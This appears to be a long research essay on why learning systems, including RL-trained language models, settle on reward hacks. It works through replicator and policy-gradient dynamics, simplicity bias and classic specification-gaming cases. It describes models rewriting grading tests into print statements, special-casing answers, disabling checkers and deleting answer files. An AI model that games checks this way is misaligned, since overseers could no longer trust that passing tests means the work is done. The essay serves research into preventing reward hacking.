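The formula Aᵏ assumes that the agent is equally likely to choose any action, which is a very poor description of a language model that has already learned from human text and code. The probability that such a model produces a behaviour is the product of the probabilities of its individual choices, each given the choices before it. Suppose an honest solution and an exploit both earn nothing until they are complete. The honest solution takes 15 choices and the model gets each right 90% of the time, so about 21% of attempts succeed and the first success takes about five. The exploit takes only five choices, but the model makes each one only 10% of the time, so the exploit takes about 100,000 attempts to appear. The model therefore finds the honest solution much sooner, even though the exploit needs less coordination.

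Prior learning can also favour the exploit. If the model has seen many programs that return a fixed answer and few that solve the kind of problem it faces, it may produce the exploit often from the start. Researchers have to measure how often the model produces each behaviour at baseline, because counting the choices each one requires doesn't show which is more common. Even with prior learning, if the model makes each correct choice in an unfamiliar behaviour with a probability of 10%, every additional choice required before the reward makes the average wait ten times longer.

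## Why the first rewarded behaviour spreads, and when it is displaced

Search has to find a rewarded behaviour only once, but a behaviour that appears in one attempt out of thousands barely affects a policy. Whether and how fast it spreads depends on its current frequency and on how its reward compares with the average. The calculation is simplest when the policy chooses among a few fixed behaviours, each with its own average reward, counting failed attempts as zero.

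Suppose each candidate in an evolving population leaves offspring in proportion to its reward. If a behaviour has frequency p and reward r, and the population's average reward is R, its frequency in the next generation is p × r/R. A behaviour that earns twice the average therefore doubles in frequency. Evolutionary game theorists use a continuous version of this rule, the *replicator equation*, in which a behaviour's frequency grows at the rate p × (r − R). R rises as better behaviours spread, so a behaviour whose reward starts above the average can later fall below it and decline.

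R cancels out when two behaviours are compared. The ratio of their frequencies changes exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between their rewards. An exploit that earns one point while everything else earns nothing therefore reaches half of all attempts at time ln((1 − p)/p), where p is its baseline frequency. That time is 4.6 for an exploit that starts at 1% and 13.8 for one that starts at one in a million. The time units are arbitrary, since doubling the learning rate halves all these times.

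So an exploit that is 10,000 times rarer takes only three times as long to become common, but blind search needs 10,000 times as many attempts to find it. Rarity therefore mostly delays discovery. Real training is less orderly, as Deng and colleagues found with their cheating programmers.

### An exploit that leads and then loses

Suppose an exploit starts at 1% of attempts and earns 0.8, the intended skill starts at 0.01% and earns 1, and everything else earns nothing. The replicator equation gives these frequencies:

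| Time | Exploit | Skill | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% | 98.99% |
| 6 | 54% | 2% | 44% |
| 11 | 90% | 8% | 1% |
| 23 | 50% | 50% | almost 0% |
| 46 | 1% | 99% | almost 0% |

The exploit starts at about 1% of the frequency of everything else and gains on it at a rate of 0.8, so the two are equally common at ln(99)/0.8, or about time 6. The skill starts at 1% of the exploit's frequency and gains on it at a rate of only 0.2, so it catches up at ln(100)/0.2, or about time 23. The exploit's share peaks at 91% shortly before time 11, when the average reward reaches 0.8, and then declines because the exploit earns less than the average.

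Anyone who stopped this run at time 11 would conclude that training had settled on the exploit. The skill can still overtake it later, but the exploit's lead can last a long time. If the exploit earned 0.99, the skill would need until about time 460 to catch up. If both earned the same, the skill would never catch up, because the exploit would stay 100 times as common.

### Ordinary policy gradients favour what is already common

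Policy-gradient methods usually adjust a number for each behaviour, called its *logit*. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, making a behaviour's probability p proportional to e^θ, where θ is its logit. A small increase in θ raises p by p(1 − p) per unit and lowers the other behaviours' probabilities by the same total, in proportion to their current values. The average reward R therefore changes by p × (r − R) per unit, where r is the behaviour's own reward, and gradient ascent moves the logit at that rate.

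The same expression appears in the replicator equation, but there it gives the growth of the frequency itself, which corresponds to moving the logit at a rate of r − R, without the factor p. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) points out that the extra factor makes a policy very slow to take up an action it has nearly stopped using. A rare behaviour appears in few attempts, so it is seldom reinforced.

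The factor also makes the more common of two behaviours pull further ahead when both earn the same reward, r. The log of the ratio of their probabilities, p₁/p₂, changes at a rate of (p₁ − p₂) × (r − R), which is positive as long as the first is more common and some other behaviour still earns less. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove this for any number of behaviours that share the highest reward, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*.

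Suppose a policy starts with a 2% probability of using an exploit and a 1% probability of using a skill. Both earn one point, and everything else earns nothing. By the time everything else has fallen to 1%, ordinary policy gradient has raised the exploit to 97% and the skill to 2%. Under the replicator equation, the two would have kept their 2:1 ratio and reached 66% and 33%.

Barzdukas and colleagues also ran an experiment that fits this pattern. They trained a small language model to imitate a mixture of three characters answering multiple-choice questions, with each question labelled by year. The first character made up 80% of the mixture and answered only questions labelled 2024. The second made up 15% and also answered those labelled 2025, and the third made up 5% and answered questions from all three years, 2024 to 2026. Each refused all later questions. The researchers then used reinforcement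 learning on questions labelled 2025, for which the 15% and 5% characters earned the same reward. The model improved on 2025 questions but still did badly on 2026 ones, as it would if the 15% character had crowded out the 5% one.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives a similar bias for correct answers from language models. The more likely a correct answer was before training, the more likely training is to raise its probability, and the size of the increase is proportional to the starting probability. The same should hold for an exploit that passes the same check as an honest answer.

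### How slow the escape can be

The worked example above ends the same way under ordinary policy gradient with the same learning rate, but takes far longer. The exploit passes everything else at about time 67 instead of 6, and the skill passes the exploit at about time 3.2 million instead of 23. In between, the skill's frequency falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 570,000, even though it earns the highest reward throughout.

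In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) call the mechanism self-trapping. When a policy nearly always uses the second-best behaviour, occasional use of a worse behaviour pulls the average reward slightly below what the second-best one earns. The second-best behaviour's logit therefore keeps rising, and the factor p barely slows it because p is close to 1. The best behaviour has a larger advantage over the average, but its logit barely rises because that advantage is multiplied by a tiny p.

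*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, an earlier paper by Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), shows how much the starting policy affects the speed of learning. In its example, three actions earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts by choosing the worst one 94% of the time. If it starts by choosing the best action 5% of the time and the second-best 1%, it is close to optimal after 100 updates. If those two percentages are swapped, it first moves towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

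Mei and colleagues prove, however, that softmax policy gradient always reaches the best behaviour eventually, as long as it uses the exact gradient and covers every situation the agent could start from. For a single choice among actions, the shortfall in reward after t updates is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the policy ever gives the best action. An inferior exploit is therefore never permanent in this idealized setting, but the bound is of little use if the best action becomes very rare during training.

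Learning can take far longer in tasks with many steps. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a task with at most three actions in each state. Learning starts from a policy that chooses among them evenly. The key states form a chain, and the time needed to learn the right action in one of them is at least the 1.5th power of the time needed two states earlier, up to a constant. Ignoring the constant, 1,000 updates at one state would become about 32,000 two states later and 5.6 million two states after that. The task was designed to be as hard as possible, so it doesn't show how often ordinary tasks behave this way.

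The slowness comes from the update rule, and other rules avoid much of it. *Natural policy gradient* rescales the update to remove the factor p. For a simple choice, this gives exactly the replicator equation. Li, Wei and colleagues note that this method underlies PPO, so the figure of 3.2 million does not predict how slow the methods people use will be. Mei and Osband instead reduce the weight of actions that did worse than average, especially rare ones. In the limiting form of their method, the time to leave a second-best action grows only with the logarithm of how far behind the best action is. They also construct a case in which the method gets stuck because different situations share parameters, as they do in any neural network. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the method still recovered from bad starting points faster than ordinary policy gradient.

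### What keeps an exploit in place

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential early list of research problems, warns that once an agent "finds an easy way to get high reward, it won't be inclined to stop". This wording suggests a settled preference, but in the equations the agent does stop if a higher-reward behaviour occurs often enough to be reinforced. An exploit therefore lasts only if something prevents that reinforcement.

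One obstacle is that training uses a limited number of attempts. In the equations, every behaviour is always present in proportion to its frequency, but a skill that appears in 1 in 10,000 attempts has only a 0.16% chance to appear, and so be reinforced, in a batch of 16.

The exploit's success then makes the skill even rarer, because a policy explores by varying its own behaviour, and it varies less as the exploit becomes more common. Suppose the exploit grows from 1% to 99% of attempts before the skill has ever appeared, and the other behaviours shrink in equal proportion. The skill's frequency falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million, so the expected wait for it becomes about 100 times longer.

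*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) analyses both effects in GRPO, a widely used method for training language models. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of K attempts, a solution with a frequency far below 1/K will rarely be sampled, so it is unlikely to recover. The paper confirms this in a small simulation with three equally correct answers. Even when all three started with the same probability, chance differences between batches gave one a lead, which training amplified until that answer had almost all the probability.

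The last obstacle is a saturated reward. If an exploit already earns the maximum, the intended skill can't earn more. When every attempt in a group earns the maximum, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, gets zero for each attempt, and makes no change. Lochab and colleagues show that any mixture of fully rewarded answers is a resting point of the training objective. For example, honest code earns no more than code that passes all its tests by cheating, so it can't displace the exploit through reward.

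If the skill earns slightly more than the exploit, GRPO can amplify it quickly after a single appearance. In a group with 15 uses of the exploit and one of the skill, the skill's reward is about 3.9 standard deviations above the average. This holds whether the skill earns 0.2 or 0.002 more, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Under GRPO, earning only slightly more is therefore much less of an obstacle for the skill than appearing rarely.

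### When the easier behaviour arrives second

An exploit can also displace the intended behaviour. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analyse a policy trained on two rewards at once, such as one for correct answines and one for short answers. The easy behaviour always earns its reward, while the hard one sometimes fails. If training treats the two rewards equally, then under GRPO's average update the policy eventually produces only the easy behaviour, whatever mixture it starts from.

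In one calculated run, the hard behaviour starts at 45%, the easy one at 5%, and behaviour that earns nothing at 50%. The hard behaviour earns its reward 91% of the time, and the easy one never fails. The hard behaviour spreads at first, mostly by displacing the behaviour that earns nothing. The easy behaviour then overtakes it because its average reward is higher. In this case, ease matters because it raises the average reward, regardless of which behaviour came first. However, the proof doesn't account for chance, so it doesn't cover a policy that never samples the easy behaviour.

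Li, Woo and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for any negative number. Only about 5% of the problems had negative answers. When the two rewards had equal weight, 99.9% of the model's final answers became negative. It found a correct answer within four tries on 2.6% of new problems, compared with 48% with the correctness reward alone.

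Reducing the weight of the faulty reward delayed the takeover in this model but didn't prevent it, even at one-ninth of the weight on correctness. GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps explain why. If a group contains no correct answer, its rewards differ only because of the negative numbers, and dividing by the standard deviation makes a small bonus count as much as a large one. The larger Qwen3-4B kept solving problems at the same low weight, perhaps because it produced correct answers in more groups.

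*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes two small language models that were trained on medium and hard LeetCode problems and could rewrite the tests that graded them. Many attempts rewrote the tests from the first step, but the new tests still contained real checks, which the models' own solutions failed. For a time, the models mostly solved the problems honestly. Later they began replacing the tests with print statements, which pass regardless of what the solution does, and this exploit dominated the rest of training.

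The later exploit needed less coordination than the earlier one, because the solution and the tests no longer had to agree. The models nevertheless started with the harder version, presumably because programmers usually write tests with real checks. The researchers suggest that the period of honest work also taught the models what kind of output would pass. If so, practice at the intended task made the exploit easier to reach.

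### More training, more exploration or a different reward

The three-action example of Mei and colleagues shows that more training can remove an inferior behaviour when gradients are exact and the best action earns more. In the coding environment of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), however, doubling training from 400 to 800 steps left the rates of reward hacking nearly unchanged on the easier problem set. The researchers concluded that training had already converged by step 400. More steps could have helped only if they had introduced a behaviour that earned more than the exploit.

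Added exploration can supply the missing attempts. A common method is an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for keeping the policy's choices varied. Mei and colleagues prove that this makes policy gradient converge much faster, though it slightly changes the goal. With a bonus of strength τ, the policy ends up choosing each behaviour with a probability proportional to e^(r/τ), where r is the behaviour's reward, regardless of where the policy started. Suppose an exploit earns 0.8, a skill earns 1 and the only alternative earns nothing. With a bonus of strength 0.1, the policy ends up choosing the skill 88% of the time but still chooses the exploit 12% of the time. Mei and colleagues suggest reducing the bonus over time, or switching it off once the best action is the most common.

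Lochab and colleagues point out that in language models, an entropy bonus can also make wrong answers more common, because it encourages variety among all possible outputs. They instead add a penalty to GRPO for distributing probability unevenly among correct answers. If an automatic checker accepts an exploit, the exploit counts as correct too, so this penalty would presumably make rare honest solutions more common but also help keep the exploit from disappearing.

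*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) gives evidence that training can bring back rare behaviour. Ordinary GRPO was more likely to reinforce solutions that the model was already likely to produce. The researchers reversed this pattern by changing the reward to favour correct solutions that the model was unlikely to produce. The variety of solutions then fell at first but later recovered, whereas in the other versions it only declined. The researchers suggest that penalizing the dominant solutions allowed rarer ones to resurface. A rare exploit could resurface in the same way, but the experiment is only indirect evidence of this because all of these solutions were correct.

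A designer who notices an exploit can also stop rewarding it, but a policy that already uses it almost every time may be slow to change. Hennes and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which the learner wins by making the same choice as its opponent. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails from then on. Softmax policy gradient adapts slowly to the switch because it has almost stopped playing tails. When the researchers added a third option that always loses, the method's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. The shortfall of Hedge, an algorithm closely related to the replicator equation, stayed constant.

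In the experiment with labelled years, Barzdukas and colleagues trained the model on the 2025 questions, then switched to questions labelled 2026, which only the character that had started at 5% would answer. The result was more encouraging: the model improved on the 2026 questions, so the earlier training had apparently left that character common enough to recover. The model still did badly on questions labelled 2027, which none of the characters answered.

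## Whether learning systems prefer simple behaviour

The keypad with its 12-digit code illustrated that a short description doesn't help a search that learns only from the score. But evolution and reinforcement learning rarely edit behaviour directly. They change genes or network parameters, which then produce the behaviour. If random genes or parameters produce simple behaviour more often than complex behaviour, description length could matter. The argument that exploits are easier to reach for this reason assumes that learning systems tend to arrive at simple functions (a *simplicity bias*) and that exploits are simpler functions than intended solutions. A function here is any rule that gives an output for each input, so a policy is a function. There is a lot of evidence for the first assumption, though little of it comes from reinforcement learning. The second is true of only some exploits.

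### Random programs, networks and genes

*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) explains the idea with monkeys at keyboards. On a typewriter with M keys, a monkey has a chance of 1/M¹⁰⁰⁰ of typing "0101…" for 1,000 characters. If a computer instead runs whatever the monkey types as a program, the monkey only has to type an instruction to print "01" 500 times. That instruction takes 21 characters, so the chance rises to 1/M²¹. Most sequences of 1,000 characters have no pattern that a short program could use to print them, so they remain about as improbable as before.

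Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived that the probability of a random input producing output x is at most about 2^(−aK − b), where K is the complexity of x, estimated from how far a compression program can shorten it. The constants a and b depend on the system but not on the output. If a is 1, an output that is 20 bits more complex than another has a maximum probability about a million times lower. This limit fitted models of RNA folding, plant growth and daily biological rhythms. It applies only if the system is simple compared with its outputs. A system built from a large table of random numbers also favoured some outputs, but not the simple ones.

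The formula gives only a maximum for each output's probability, so a simple output can still be rare. Complex outputs can also be more probable as a group than simple ones, because there are far more of them.

Neural networks appear to have the same bias before any training. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They set the parameters at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice, but some appeared many times, and the most frequent were all simple. They estimated that the probabilities of different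 functions span about 39 orders of magnitude.

A strong bias toward some outcomes can outweigh a difference in reward. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of unit that folds into a shape, and many chains fold into the same one. According to *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, the most common shape for chains of 20 units is about ten billion times as frequent as the rarest. In *The Arrival of the Frequent*, Schaper and Louis (2014) simulated populations of RNA and found that the time they took to discover a shape was roughly inversely proportional to how often mutations produced it. They then made two new shapes fitter than the existing one. The shape that mutations produced more often was much more likely to take over, even when the other was far fitter, because the fitter shape appeared too late or not at all.

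Martin and colleagues got a similar result with biomorphs, the stick figures that the biologist Richard Dawkins used to illustrate natural selection. Nine genes determine each figure. The researchers examined 46 million combinations of genes and found that simple figures tended to be the most frequent. In simulations, a moderately fit figure that mutations often produced could take over before a fitter, rarer one.

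These experiments help explain why some behaviours have a higher baseline frequency than others. But a complex behaviour can still be easy to learn if each step earns a reward, as in the corridor. A simplicity bias in random parameters therefore matters most when partial progress earns no reward.

### Shortcuts in image classifiers

The other main evidence comes from trained networks, mostly image classifiers. A score guides their training, as in reinforcement learning, but every example comes with the correct label, so the network doesn't have to discover the answer by trial and error. A classifier trained to separate water birds from land birds may learn to recognize water in the background, because most of the water birds in its training photographs are near water. It then fails on a water bird standing on land. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) made "shortcut learning"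 a common name for this. According to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025), the 2020 paper connects such failures to simplicity bias.

A shortcut resembles an exploit, since it scores well in training without the ability the designer wanted. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how strongly networks prefer shortcuts. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck, so a network could find the label from either half. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images, then replaced one half of each test image with a random one. With random digits, the networks' outputs were unrelated to the correct label. With random photographs, the outputs hardly changed. The networks could learn from the photographs, since one of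 the four reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on photographs alone.

The digit also predicted the label more reliably in that experiment, so the networks might have relied on it for its accuracy rather than its simplicity. Shah and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which the simplest input predicted the label 95% of the time and each of the others predicted it perfectly. They measured an input's simplicity by how few straight pieces a boundary needed to separate the two labels. The networks still relied only on the simplest input and got about 95% of new examples right. When the researchers removed that input, the networks got 100% right.

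*Gradient starvation*, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), may explain why the better inputs had so little influence. It occurs when learning an easy feature removes the error from which the network would have learned a harder one. With two possible labels, the usual training method adjusts the network in proportion to the probability it still gives the wrong label. This probability starts at about 50%. Once the digit alone has reduced it to 1%, each image provides only a fiftieth of the original signal for learning about cars and trucks, and at 0.1% it provides a five-hundredth.

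*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of this for two features in a simplified model of a very wide network. When the features interact during training, strengthening the stronger one further reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. In one of the paper's examples, a network has to separate two groups of points that lie on interlocking curves. With the points in their original positions, the network learned a curved boundary. When the researchers moved the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, it learned to use only the horizontal position. Longer training didn't help, but a penalty on large outputs did, presumably because it kept the network from becoming so confident that the training signal disappeared.

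Similarly, GRPO stops learning when the reward is saturated. But the photograph is present in every training image, whereas an agent that always uses an exploit may never produce the intended behaviour. Gradient starvation is therefore only a partial model of how an exploit persists.

### Whether the bias is inevitable

Most of these demonstrations use artificial data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the lack of a rigorous general definition of a "feature". Features are easier to define when researchers build the images themselves. The paper offers a definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

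In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues disputed the earlier view that the bias is a fixed property of learning. They varied the activation function, the small calculation that each unit of a network applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. On images that combined digits and photographs in ten classes, ReLU networks relied entirely on the digits and did no better than chance when only the photographs were informative. An activation function designed for the purpose made the networks use the photographs much more, but with enough training they came to rely mainly on the digits again.

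Teney and colleagues conclude that the bias toward simplicity depends on the network's design and is not an unavoidable effect of gradient descent. Lai and Jin cite related experiments in which networks trained without gradients reached similar accuracy on new data. If the bias comes from the network, evolution and reinforcement learning could share it whenever they train the same kind of network. That would fit Dharna and colleagues' observation that the two methods produce closely related exploits, but it would not explain exploits in systems without networks, such as GenProg.

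### From simple functions to exploits

Even a strong simplicity bias favours an exploit only if the exploit is the simpler function, and a simple function can produce a long series of coordinated actions. Suppose a corridor has 100 junctions, the correct turn is always left, and the only reward is at the end. An agent that tosses a coin at each junction would need about 10³⁰ attempts to reach the reward. But "always go left" is one of the simplest policies, and a network with random parameters would probably produce it fairly often. An evolutionary algorithm could therefore find it almost immediately. Policy-gradient methods would benefit much less, because they usually start with a policy that chooses nearly at random at every step.

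Conversely, a short behaviour can require a complex function to trigger it. Suppose an exploit consists of pressing a button once, but the button works only during 100 arbitrary minutes of the day, and a press at any other time ends the attempt. Pressing at random finds a working minute about once in 14 tries, so the exploit needs hardly any coordination. But to use it reliably, the agent has to learn which 100 of the 1,440 minutes work, and that list takes about 520 bits to specify.

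*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for when a network should switch from a simple function to a complex one. It treats learning as finding the shortest complete description of the training labels, which consists of the bits needed to describe the function plus the bits needed to correct its errors on each example. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of error per example, while a robust solution takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The shortcut gives the shorter total description until the training set reaches 2,250 examples, and beyond that the robust solution does.

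The researchers tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. A network had to judge whether each digit was smaller or larger than five, but the digit's colour and a small watermark also gave clues. Colour was a simple shortcut, and with more training data the networks switched from colour to the digit's shape, as the theory predicts. The watermark was a better clue than the shape, but using it meant memorizing many arbitrary patterns. Because the shape was simpler to use, the networks relied on it, as intended, when they had a moderate amount of data, and switched to the watermark only when they had more.

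The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Marty and colleagues estimated a function's complexity from how much data a network needed to learn it, so "simple" here means something close to "quick to learn". The prediction could still have failed, because the estimates came from separate runs, each with only one useful clue.

A similar calculation applies to *special-casing*, in which a program returns the expected answers to particular tests instead of solving the general problem. Suppose each hard-coded answer takes 40 bits and a general program takes 400 bits however many tests there are. Special-casing n tests then takes 40n bits, so it is simpler than the general program for fewer than 10 tests and more complex for more than 10. The table adds a third option, a program that disables the checker, which is assumed to take 60 bits.

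| Number of tests | Special-casing | General program | Disabling the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 bits | 400 bits | 60 bits |
| 10 | 400 bits | 400 bits | 60 bits |
| 50 | 2,000 bits | 400 bits | 60 bits |

If probability halved with each additional bit, the preference would change abruptly at 10 tests. With nine tests, special-casing would be about a trillion times as likely as the general program, and with 11 the reverse would be true. Real systems won't follow this rule so exactly, but adding tests should move the preference towards the intended solution. More tests don't lengthen an exploit like disabling the checker or GenProg's empty list. A designer has to block such an exploit, for example with a test that rejects an empty list.

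The calculation also changes if we measure the policy that writes the programs rather than the programs themselves. Suppose a language model trains on 1,000 problems, each with 20 tests whose answers appear in the prompt. The special-cased programs would take 800,000 bits in total and the general programs 400,000. But a policy can write all the special-cased programs just by copying the answers from the prompt, whereas a policy that writes the general programs needs the skill to solve 1,000 different problems. A preference for simple policies may therefore favour the exploit, even though the general programs are shorter.

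Prior learning complicates this comparison again. Marty and colleagues suggest that a robust solution requires less additional description when a network has already learned from varied data. A model that can already program doesn't have to learn programming from the reward, so the honest policy may require only a small change. The comparison therefore depends on how much each policy adds to what the model has already learned, which is much harder to calculate than the length of a program.

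### Evidence from reinforcement learning

To test directly whether learning systems prefer simple behaviour, researchers would give an agent a task in which an exploit and the intended solution earn the same reward, record in advance which is the simpler function, and see which one the agent learns. The available evidence is less direct. The evolved networks that scored well while ignoring their inputs suggest such a preference, but nobody chose a measure of simplicity before those runs.

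Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, designed a reinforcement learning network meant to favour simple functions. They gave untrained networks a grid of inputs and measured how rapidly the output varied, counting slow variation as simple. On difficult tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, the designs with higher simplicity scores also earned more reward. The full design earned about 550 points more on average than a standard network. But they didn't measure the simplicity of the learned policies. They explain that such comparisons are difficult in reinforcement learning because the training data keep changing, so they rely on earlier studies that link a network's simplicity before training to its simplicity afterwards.

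Simple actions are different from simple networks. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (Saanum, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an agent's actions follow a repeating pattern. In one task, the shortest path to a goal alternated between moving up and moving right. Agents trained with SAC, a common method, took many different paths. They preferred the alternating path only when they were also rewarded for predictable sequences of actions. The result gives no sign that reinforcement learning favours simple sequences by default, although SAC rewards variety, which could hide a weak preference for simplicity.

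Adding a preference for simplicity can also reduce the reward an agent earns. One method that Saanum and colleagues tried produced a simulated walker that pushed itself along mostly with its left leg. On the walking, running and hopping tasks, this method earned only about 75% as much reward as another of their methods, which rewarded action sequences that a standard compression program could shorten. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in two small grid games, where a policy counted as simpler if its actions depended less on the agent's current situation. As the penalty on complexity increased, the agents' policies became simpler and earned less reward.

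## Classical cases in which the exploit needed less coordination

If optimizers settle on exploits because exploits are easier to reach, then in the well-known cases the exploit should have needed less coordination than the intended skill and appeared earlier in the run. A description of the behaviour is usually enough to judge coordination, but judging the order requires a record of the run. Few researchers published one, because most noticed the exploit only when they looked at the finished result.

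An optimizer may also settle on an exploit because it earns more reward than the intended skill could, even if the exploit is no easier to reach.

### Bodies that fell over

Karl Sims's 1994 virtual creatures had bodies made of connected blocks, and small neural networks turned their joints. Body and network evolved together. A creature's fitness was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion, but according to Lehman and colleagues, his first attempts produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which added a somersault to travel further.

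Falling needed a tall body and almost nothing from the network, and evolution could improve it gradually. A rigid tower that topples without sliding moves its centre of gravity sideways by half its height, so over ten seconds a two-metre tower averages 0.1 metres per second and a ten-metre tower averages 0.5. Every mutation that made the body taller therefore raised its fitness. Walking needs several joints to push repeatedly in the right order, on a body that stays balanced. A clumsy shuffle would also have earned some fitness, so walking could have improved gradually too, but each improvement probably required changes to body and network that suited each other.

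Sims then let each creature settle before measuring its speed, and after that he got creatures that moved themselves. Falling therefore came before walking in the sequence of experiments, but it may not have come first within a run. Some creatures in the early populations may have shuffled along before the towers replaced them, though nobody seems to have recorded whether they did.

Higher scores could also have played a part, because a tower falls only once and so does better in a short trial. If the trial had lasted 100 seconds, the ten-metre tower would have averaged 0.05 metres per second, and a creature crawling at 0.1 metres per second would have beaten it. Longer trials would have shown whether towers still evolved first and whether they then died out.

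Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump. His first measure of jump height also rewarded creatures for being tall, so he changed it to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some of the creatures that evolved were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better. They had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung into the air as the body turned over.

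This took only a top-heavy body, one kick and gravity. A real jump is also a single push, but it must be much stronger and may need several joints to straighten together, so the difference in coordination is smaller than in Sims's case. The difference in score is large. The foot rises by roughly the length of the pole, so longer poles score higher, while a jumper can go only as high as its joints can push it. With a tenfold advantage, the poles would probably have replaced even a population of good jumpers. Krcah noticed the exploit in the scores at the end of the experiment, and Lehman and colleagues don't say when it arose.

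### Programs that passed broken tests

GenProg produced another strange repair in a project on compiled programs, where the tests compared a program's output file with a file of trusted answers. According to Weimer's slides, GenProg's repair deleted the trusted file and output nothing. Lehman and colleagues report that after several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, though all were obviously still broken. One program had deleted the answer files when it ran, and without them the test gave full marks to every program in the population.

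The exploit required one program to delete some files once. Neither account gives the number of edits behind it, so it is hard to compare the coordination it needed with that of a real repair. However, it did not need amplification. A behaviour normally has to spread from the candidate that first shows it, but here one program's deletion changed the test for every other program.

GenProg stops searching when a program passes every test, so it cannot have found a real repair before the exploit in that run. A real repair would also have earned the top score, so a difference in score doesn't explain the result. The exploit was either easier to reach or one of many wrong solutions that together outnumbered the right one.

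Another repair exploited a mismatch in how PHP's test scripts and GenProg's own wrapper decoded the exit status, the number an operating system uses to report how a program ended. Because of the mismatch, a program that crashed could register as having passed. GenProg's repair made the program crash every time, which must be among the easiest behaviours for a random edit to produce.

The sleeping programs are a weaker example. To stop runaway programs, the researchers had limited how much processor time each could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used almost none. A program needs only one instruction to go to sleep. But a sleeping program produces no output, and neither account gives its score, so it may have avoided the limit by accident without improving its score. Researchers would have noticed it anyway, because a sleeping program holds up the whole experiment,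 unlike one in an ordinary endless loop, which stops when it hits the limit.

Based on these failures, Weimer suggests that before using a test, people should ask whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes could pass it. An empty program passes any test that checks only that the program finishes within ten seconds, or only that some forbidden text is missing from the output. All three behaviours need hardly any coordination, so asking these questions amounts to predicting, before the run, which exploits a search is likely to reach. This partly answers the charge of circularity, although Weimer compiled the list after seeing such exploits happen.

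### An aircraft brake

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved programs to control a brake for landing aircraft. An incoming plane hooks onto a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the program decides how hard to brake the drums. According to *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999), a good program had to stop the plane within 335 metres without subjecting the pilot to more than 2.8 g, putting more than 360 kilonewtons of force on the cable, or overloading the plane's structure. Every ten metres, the program chose a new brake pressure based on how much cable had run out and how fast the drum was turning.

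The task was hard because the planes weighed anywhere from 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms, and the program was not given each plane's mass. Stopping within 335 metres takes a steady force of about 263 kilonewtons for the planes with the most energy. The same force would slow the lightest plane at 6.7 g, more than twice the limit. A program therefore has to estimate the plane's mass from how the drum slows down and adjust the pressure accordingly.

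The exploit required only that a program brake with enormous force. The simulator's calculation then overflowed, meaning the number was too large to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator registered no force on the plane, cable or pilot, and the program got a nearly perfect score. Programs built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division can easily produce very large numbers by accident. For example, three multiplications are enough to get from 335 to 12.6 billion (335 × 335 × 335 × 335).

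Feldt had expected the problem to take many generations, but according to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect solutions appeared "almost immediately". His 1999 paper describes 400 runs on the same task in which the programs evidently did have to brake. Each run evolved 1,000 programs for 200 generations, and Feldt kept the best program from each. Most of those programs still exceeded the 2.8 g limit for light, fast planes, though often only slightly. "Almost immediately" suggests that the exploit took a few generations at most, whereas the intended solutions were usually still imperfect after as many as 200,000 candidates.

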